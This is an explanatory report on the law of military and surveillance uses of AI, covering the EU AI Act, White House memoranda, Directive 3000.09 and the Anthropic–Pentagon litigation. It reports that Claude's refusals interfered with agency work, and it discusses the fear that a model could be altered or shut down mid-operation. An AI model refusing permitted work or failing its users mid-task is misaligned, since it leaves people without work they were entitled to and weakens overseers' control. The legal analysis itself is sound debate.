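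The word "exclusively" determines how the Act treats dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Suppose a French company sells the same document-analysis system to the army, a hospital and the police. The company has to meet the Act's requirements because some of its customers are civilian. The army's use is still exempt, while the hospital and the police have to follow any rules that apply to theirs. If the company had built the system only for the army, and the army later lent it to the police for a criminal investigation, the Act would apply to its use in that investigation. Most of this detail comes from recital 24, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the article.

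The exemption can make the same conduct legal for one agency and illegal for another. The Act bans the use of AI to build facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet or security cameras. A police force that did this to catch burglars would break the Act, but an intelligence service that did it for national security would not. Governments therefore have a reason to classify more of their work as national security. Under Recital 24, the Act covers "public security" but not national security, and a minister could describe a violent protest as a matter of either.

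Developers benefit less from the exemption than agencies do. The exemption refers to AI systems, while the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models arise when a company puts the model on the European market. A company that also sells its public model to an army still has those duties.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence. Countries don't have to apply it to national security either, but their activities in that area must still respect international law, including human-rights law. The United States signed the convention under President Biden but has not ratified it.

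European agencies exempt from these AI rules must still obey the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body authorised it. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI model that reads intercepted messages, although the case didn't involve AI.

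American civilian agencies follow a 2025 White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits or jobs, they must test the AI first, assess its effects, have people oversee it and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't cover AI that forms part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems mainly by what they do. Systems used for intelligence, weapons or commanding troops count, but routine payroll and personnel software generally doesn't. A Pentagon office that screens job applicants with a chatbot may therefore have to follow stricter AI rules than one that uses the same chatbot to find targets.

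### Is the 2024 list of prohibited uses still in force?

The Biden administration had tried to fill this gap in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25 and a framework that listed what agencies could not do with AI, even inside national security systems. For example, they could not track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. A person also had to remain involved in the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

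The list almost certainly no longer applies. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The framework containing the list was guidance issued under the old memorandum.

Some of the listed uses are still illegal for other reasons. An agency that punished people for their political speech would violate the First Amendment even without a memorandum. Other uses were prohibited only by policy, such as producing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader. On nuclear weapons, Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2025 endorsed human involvement, but as a statement of policy rather than a prohibition.

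Trump's memorandum replaces the list with broader language. Security agencies may not use AI to suppress free speech, build in ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, because the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. The memorandum also ordered officials to write separate AI rules for national security systems within 90 days and to keep them consistent with the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", so some of the lost protections could return. At least part of the new policy will be secret, since the memorandum calls for a classified annex.

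The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies replacing the Biden memorandum by saying that it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". Outside readers disagree about the new memorandum. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, groups it with the June order on testing as a sign of a "more cautious, custodial stance". EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), thinks it pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare has a point about reliability, because the memorandum requires testing and systems that people can control. EPIC's reading fits the text better on surveillance, because the memorandum replaces a specific list with a promise to obey existing law.

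### A million profiles from purchased data

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys a year of location and web-browsing records on a million American residents from a data broker. It then has a model write a profile of each person that covers their home, workplace, friends, health problems and religion.

The purchase itself would not be new. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* quotes Senator Ron Wyden, who has investigated the practice, as saying that the Pentagon has bought and analysed "vast amounts" of such data for years. A declassified intelligence report from 2022 also describes government purchases of commercial data. When someone asked OpenAI's head of national security whether the company's Pentagon contract would allow bulk analysis of commercial data, she wrongly replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do it.

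Under the Fourth Amendment, the answer depends on whether buying data counts as a search. The Supreme Court protected location records in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, but in both cases investigators had compelled a company to hand over the records. The government can argue that a broker sells willingly, and that an agency may buy what any advertiser can. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in a 2021 memorandum to Wyden's office, saying it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercial data.

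The opposing argument is that *Carpenter* depended on how much a long record of someone's movements reveals, which is the same whether the government demands the record or buys it. A federal appeals court accepted something close to this in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). A contractor's planes had photographed most of the city for the police, who could use the images to follow people's movements. The court held that looking through this data was a search. That court's rulings bind federal trial courts in Virginia and Maryland, where the Pentagon and the NSA have their headquarters. But the police had commissioned those photographs, whereas a broker's data already exists and is for sale. The Supreme Court has not decided whether *Carpenter* applies to data the government buys.

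The surveillance statutes leave a large gap for data that agencies buy. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order for "electronic surveillance", but defines this in terms of intercepting communications or using a surveillance device, which doesn't cover buying a database. The Stored Communications Act generally bars phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it mostly doesn't cover data brokers. An app can therefore sell a user's location to a broker, and the broker can sell it to an agency that would have needed a warrant to get similar records from the phone company. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219–199 to close this gap with the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

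The Privacy Act of 1974 is a more useful obstacle because it forbids agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights. The exceptions are when a statute or the person allows it, or when the record falls within an authorised law-enforcement activity. A profile that noted which mosque or protest someone attended could easily break this rule. Intelligence agencies can exempt their files from much of the act, but not from this provision. But some courts have read the law-enforcement exception broadly.

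The tightest limits come from the Pentagon's own rules for intelligence work, which the attorney general approves. Staff need an authorised intelligence purpose before they collect information about Americans, and very large or sensitive collections call for extra safeguards. The rules treat information that anyone can buy as "publicly available", which makes it easier to collect. In its 2021 memorandum, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it kept American location data in a separate database. Staff needed approval from the agency's lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders to search it, and had received that approval five times in two and a half years.

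An agency that profiled a whole city out of curiosity would break its own rules. If it profiled the same million residents to look for foreign spies, its lawyers might well approve, and a court might never hear about it. The executive branch can also loosen these rules without Congress's approval.

A contract that bans "surveillance" might not prevent the profiling either. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he doubted the Pentagon would call it surveillance to build dossiers from federal and commercial databases. (Carson co-founded a political group that is partly funded by Anthropic.) A ban on analysing purchased data about Americans in bulk would leave less room for argument.

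### A weapon that selects its own targets

If the Pentagon put a model on an armed drone that finds and attacks targets without a person approving each one, the law of armed conflict would apply. The attacking side must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians. It may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and it must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

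These duties fall on people, so a commander can't pass them to a machine. But no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each target. The commander needs good reason to expect that the drone will attack lawfully where it is sent. That might be realistic for a drone hunting warships in an empty stretch of sea, but it would be much harder to justify in a city where fighters and civilians wear the same clothes. Nobody can waive this body of law, though a president can pardon someone convicted under American law of breaking it, and that may reassure a nervous officer.

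The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can watch and stop still counts as autonomous, but one that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous.

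The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive neither bans fully autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", though many people believe otherwise. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That can mean deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, without approving each shot. In a 2018 paper, the American government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary from one weapon or battle to another.

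Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. They also check for realistic testing, operator training and a legal review. Some weapons are exempt from these approvals, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or a base by shooting down incoming missiles.

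| Requirement | What it means for the drone | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Every attack must follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions | Nobody can waive it; states can agree new treaties |
| Senior approval under 3000.09 | Three officials must agree before development, and three before fielding | The deputy secretary of defense can waive it for "urgent military need" |
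| Human judgment, testing and legal review under 3000.09 | Commanders must be able to exercise judgment, and lawyers must check the weapon | The waiver for senior approval doesn't cover these, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive |
| Notice to Congress | The Pentagon must report any waiver or change to the directive within 30 days | Only Congress can remove the duty |

Congress added the duty to report waivers in its defence act for fiscal year 2026. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces the text, which requires a notice to describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the Pentagon expects it to last. Congress doesn't have to approve the waiver, and may learn of it only after a month of fighting.

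The Pentagon may also have a way around this duty. The duty applies to a waiver "under" Directive 3000.09, which gives the waiver power to the deputy secretary. The January memorandum doesn't mention the directive, but it lets the Barrier Removal Board waive non-statutory requirements in general. If the board excused a weapon from review, the Pentagon could argue that it had no duty to tell Congress because the waiver came under the memorandum. That argument looks weak, because Congress obviously wanted to know whenever a weapon skipped its review. But the Pentagon's record on openness isn't encouraging. Officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

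The directive has a larger gap for language models, because it covers weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities. A model that only recommends targets to an officer is at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon, so it doesn't need the senior approvals. The directive requires the operator to keep control over the choice of targets, but it doesn't set a minimum time for that choice. An officer who approves a suggestion every 45 seconds could meet that requirement while relying almost entirely on the model. The law of armed conflict would still require the officer to take feasible precautions, and a longer look at each target will often be feasible.

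This may soon change, because Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new version appears to be public. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours modest changes to the definitions. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to study the dangers to American troops. He also warned that a serious incident could lead other countries to withdraw access to bases or airspace, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

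Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill that is meant to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). If it became law, the Pentagon couldn't remove it by rewriting its own policy, as it could with a directive.

Allied governments use similarly flexible wording. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, Britain's military policy on AI calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states told a UN expert group that they wanted "meaningful human control". That sounds stricter, but a government could also argue about what "meaningful" requires.

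### Does existing law go far enough?

Those who think the law restrains security agencies enough can point out that it applies whatever tool an official uses. An officer who bombs a clinic on a model's advice has the same duties as one who bombs it after misreading a map, and Trump's memorandum keeps commanders "responsible and accountable". Some violations of the law are crimes, whereas a customer who breaks a usage policy risks little more than losing the product. Legislators, unlike AI executives, also have to face voters. Courts can adapt old rules to new technology, as the Supreme Court did with cellphone location records in *Carpenter*.

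During negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to emails that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes. The company also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The labour needed for the million profiles shows what Anthropic meant. If each profile took an analyst one working day, the job would take about 4,000 years of labour, and no agency would attempt it without an extraordinary reason. A model could do a rough version in days, so an agency might attempt it just to see what turned up. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a car. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional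 nor statutory, but practical".

Anthropic's argument is therefore strong for surveillance. Congress wrote the main statutes to control how the government obtains information, and left it fairly free to analyse whatever it had obtained lawfully. That was tolerable when analysis was slow and expensive. The argument is weaker for weapons because, under the law of armed conflict, an attack's legality depends on its target and expected harm, however cheaply a machine selected the target. The greater difficulty with weapons is factual, because a commander has to know how often the model makes mistakes. The directive's testing requirements are supposed to provide that knowledge, but they are policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

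Courts may eventually extend the Fourth Amendment to bulk analysis, but they work slowly. The robbery that led to *Chatrie* took place in 2019, and the Supreme Court ruled on the search in 2026. By contrast, Hegseth told the Pentagon in a January memorandum to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release.

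## What happened when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use?

When Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude, the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its systems, and President Trump told every other federal agency to stop using it. In August 2026 a judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. In September an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep its own ban, which the Pentagon had also issued under a different law.

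### Four months of talks

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In such warfare, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes it, Claude could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike by itself.

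Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet do the work reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He wrote on 15 January that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and fail, and were "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

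Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and in February he discussed the subject with *The New York Times*. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". The two courts later drew opposite conclusions from this quarrel.

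### The ultimatum and the ban

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He didn't suggest that Claude was insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused.

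Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that used Anthropic's products six months to phase them out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help.

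A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred those companies from buying Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

Civilian agencies began complying within hours. The personnel office blocked Claude, the housing-finance regulator ended all use of Anthropic's products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use a Claude model. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

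The Pentagon prepared its formal justification after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. He used two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies across the government exclude risky information technology.

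On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and to apply the ban to defence contractors' work.

### Why the Pentagon wouldn't accept the restrictions

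Michael's main objection was that Anthropic wanted to constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". Voters can elect and remove the president and members of Congress, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. A company that makes artillery shells doesn't get to decide where the Army fires them. If every supplier could add its own moral rules, a commander might have to check a dozen contracts before using equipment the law allows.

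The Pentagon also thought the restrictions could get in the way during a crisis. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could seek an exception to one of the bans, but only by calling the company in real time. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for an executive to answer the phone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a broader role in military decisions. Anthropic was probably trying to be flexible, but its offer made the fear of a veto more reasonable.

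Michael's doubts grew after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. The episode gave him "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might make Claude stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising the appeals court's opinion. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to the use of its tools in that operation. The court record doesn't show what the executive asked.

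The Pentagon's best technical argument is that tests of future Claude models might miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The military will want newer versions, Anthropic decides how to train them, and nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads ordinary software. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court's hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Claude's refusals had already interfered with work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although that agency was using the commercial version.

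These risks mattered more because the Pentagon could not quickly replace Claude. By February 2026, agencies had been using it for more than a year, contractors had built products around it, and Hegseth thought removing it could take six months. A supplier this hard to replace has a lot of bargaining power. Even if Amodei never misused that power, a later chief executive or a new owner might. On this view, the Pentagon had good reason to end its dependence before a major war made that impossible.

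### Why Anthropic kept them

Anthropic argued that it was describing the limits of its own product. A shell maker that knew its fuses failed in cold weather should tell the Army, and might refuse to sell its shells for use in the Arctic. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. The restrictions covered two of the Pentagon's many uses for Claude.

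The Pentagon had also accepted those restrictions for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. It recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before 2 March 2026. Outside the negotiations over the restrictions, Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance.

Anthropic's reliability argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because a model could be very good at sorting purchased location data. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but the company's deeper objection was that the law allows too much surveillance. That is a political judgment, and the Pentagon could fairly ask why a company should make it. Anthropic would answer that any business may decline to sell a service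 it considers harmful, as long as the customer is free to buy elsewhere.

The Pentagon was free to switch to another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. Its worries about relying on Anthropic were therefore a good reason to switch, but a much weaker reason to stop the boot company from buying Claude.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Its challenge under the 2018 law went to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, as Congress requires. The rest of the case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

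Lin first considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment protects. Under the test she applied, the company had to show that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in what the government did. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Michael's memorandum was strong evidence for Anthropic. He wrote that the risk rose when the company used the talks for public relations and began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Lin also considered it significant that nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about sabotage until the dispute became public.

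The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had quietly refused to sign. But its lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that the company couldn't have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms. If so, the government had undermined its own explanation, because Hegseth had presented it as the consequence of refusing them. The Pentagon could answer that a company that signs at least shows that it can be trusted, but this makes the risk depend largely on the company's attitude.

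Lin also ruled that Anthropic didn't fit the 2010 law, which addresses the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as aimed at hidden attacks, such as malicious code, and not at a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. Many technology suppliers could slip something harmful into an update, but in her view the government had identified nothing that made Anthropic more likely to do so.

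The Pentagon's technical explanation changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't access a deployed model, and a week later Michael filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk from updates. Lin thought the Pentagon could have avoided this misunderstanding by asking Anthropic before acting.

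She found several other errors in how the Pentagon made the designation:

- Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work. His letters to the committees contained no such discussion.
- The department's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.
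- The Pentagon gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, although Lin found no emergency that would excuse this. Nine days before her ruling, the D.C. Circuit had found that the Pentagon owed advance notice to Hesai, a company it had labelled a "Chinese military company".

The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order against all commercial activity with Anthropic, and asked Lin to assume that he hadn't meant it literally. She declined, partly because the Pentagon could enforce the order by quietly giving future contracts to someone else.

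Anthropic didn't win on every claim. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some of its claims about agencies that had taken only temporary steps. Her ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as long as it does so lawfully.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under the 2018 law. In April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend that exclusion while the case continued. Their order appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a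 military conflict.

On 25 September the same judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. Unlike the 2010 law, it doesn't require an adversary.

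The majority interpreted "manipulate" to include training Claude to refuse some tasks, which Anthropic does openly. Those refusals had stopped government users more than once. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes it.

Anthropic pointed out that it cannot remotely turn off a deployed Claude. This didn't persuade the majority, because the company still decides how each new version will behave, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

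This reasoning has a gap, because the two clauses Anthropic refused to drop were promises in a contract, and deleting them wouldn't have changed how Claude was trained. If the danger came from trained refusals, the Pentagon needed a differently trained model or better tests. The majority's stronger point is that the dispute left the Pentagon unsure what Anthropic would do next. A commander has to plan around that uncertainty even if the company would never take advantage of it.

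The 2018 law also requires the secretary to find that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" because reviewing every contractor's use of Claude would be slow, expensive and uncertain. It found that the lack of advance notice did no lasting harm. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, the company responded, and Hegseth turned the company down on 3 June.

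On free speech, the majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety and that exclusion is a serious penalty, but it found no causal link between the two. The majority relied mainly on timing, as long extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) show. Anthropic had advocated restrictions since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large agreement in 2025. After Amodei's January essay, the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only when the talks broke down. The majority read Hegseth's insults as "flourishes" in a post that was mostly about a contract.

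### How can both rulings stand?

| Question | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which measures did it review? | The designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commerce with Anthropic | The exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Who can create a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, because the law is aimed at sabotage and subversion | No, openly restricting a product can be enough |
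| Did the government retaliate against speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, after the exclusion |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, 2–1 |

The rulings are compatible on the statutes because a company can meet the broader definition of a risk without meeting the narrower one. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the 2010 law, according to Bot Mutiny. Neither ruling binds the other court. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a separate decision under a law that gives it exclusive jurisdiction, and Lin's court is in California, which belongs to a different federal circuit.

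As a result, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it. A company that builds targeting software for the Pentagon, for example, can't put Claude in that software. But the Pentagon can't rely on the 2010 designation or punish a contractor for unrelated business with Anthropic, so the boot company can buy Claude for its accountants. Civilian agencies can't enforce Trump's ban.

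The rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because the courts looked at the same few weeks and reached opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted. Part of the difference comes from who had the burden of proof, since the side that bears it tends to lose when the evidence is mixed. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that the speech caused the exclusion.

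A contract dispute could plausibly explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, and the D.C. Circuit's timeline supports that explanation. But it can't explain why the housing-finance regulator had to stop as well, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from companies' civilian business. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for those broader measures and more debatable for the designation itself, though Michael's complaints about the press make it hard to believe that Anthropic's speech played no part.

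### Henderson's dissent and the appeal

Judge Henderson thought the 2018 law didn't allow the exclusion, so she didn't rule on free speech. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and took it to cover acts that are deliberately subversive and deceptive. She concluded that Congress hadn't meant to include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

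She also warned that, under the majority's reading, a company that replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat itself. This seems right, because every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and on a literal reading that is manipulating a product to deny some function. The secretary would still have to find that excluding a company was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the majority accepted a fairly thin explanation on that point.

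The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" when it could have written "adversary" again, as it had in 2010. That is a good argument about who can create a risk but a weaker one about what they have to do, since insiders and criminals who aren't foreign enemies can also sabotage a product.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling treats more kinds of conduct as a supply-chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat.

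On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, which a three-judge panel had decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases aren't many to base a prediction on. If the full court declines or rules against Anthropic, the company can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

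The government has its own appeal pending in California, filed in April against Lin's preliminary order. Both sides agreed to put it on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Its three published red lines prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two sound almost identical to Anthropic's restrictions. But Anthropic wanted its bans to apply even to lawful uses, while OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and ties its limits largely to existing law and policy.

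The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon prohibits its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target, the clause may prohibit very little. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the clause by rewriting the directive. That would be a real protection if the unpublished text supports it.

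OpenAI also relies on its cloud-only deployment, with its own filters and security-cleared staff. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the deal doesn't allow. This makes sense for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a drone that stays connected, so the filters and staff would have to catch that use.

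Critics quickly pointed out that the original surveillance language left room for analysing data the government had bought. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended it in early March. The new text bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially purchased personal data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services under the deal without a further contract change.

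The amendment is a clear improvement. A Pentagon office that used a model to profile a million residents from purchased location data would find it difficult to call this accidental. But critics objected to the word "intentionally", because surveillance of foreigners also picks up a great deal of information about Americans. An agency could analyse Americans' messages collected under section 702, for example, and argue that it hadn't intentionally conducted domestic surveillance. OpenAI could have avoided much of this problem by also restricting how the Pentagon may use information about Americans that it collects by accident.

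In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor hours after losing his own contract, so his assessment was hardly neutral. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that pledge from its AI principles in February 2025, a year before the dispute, so it no longer had a public promise that conflicted with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use".

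Google's classified agreement, described in the press in April 2026, reportedly allows use for any lawful government purpose. It also reportedly says that the system isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If so, Google got the Pentagon to acknowledge its concerns but didn't get the power to enforce limits based on them. The Pentagon's directive already uses the same flexible standard of "appropriate" oversight.

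xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work shortly before Hegseth met Amodei, and no negotiated exceptions to it are public. Its acceptance gave Hegseth a useful argument at that meeting, since he could point to suppliers that hadn't asked for any restrictions. The full texts of the Google and xAI agreements would show whether either company got more than this.

The Pentagon was therefore willing to sign contracts that mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons. It objected to Anthropic's version because the company, rather than the Pentagon's lawyers, would have had the final say on some lawful uses. A company could probably get similar limits if it accepted the government's interpretation of them.

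### Has the Pentagon stopped using Claude?

The 180-day deadline for removing Claude was at the start of September. Lin's order in March blocked the designation under the 2010 law, but it didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The exclusion under the 2018 law also remained in force, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude throughout the litigation.

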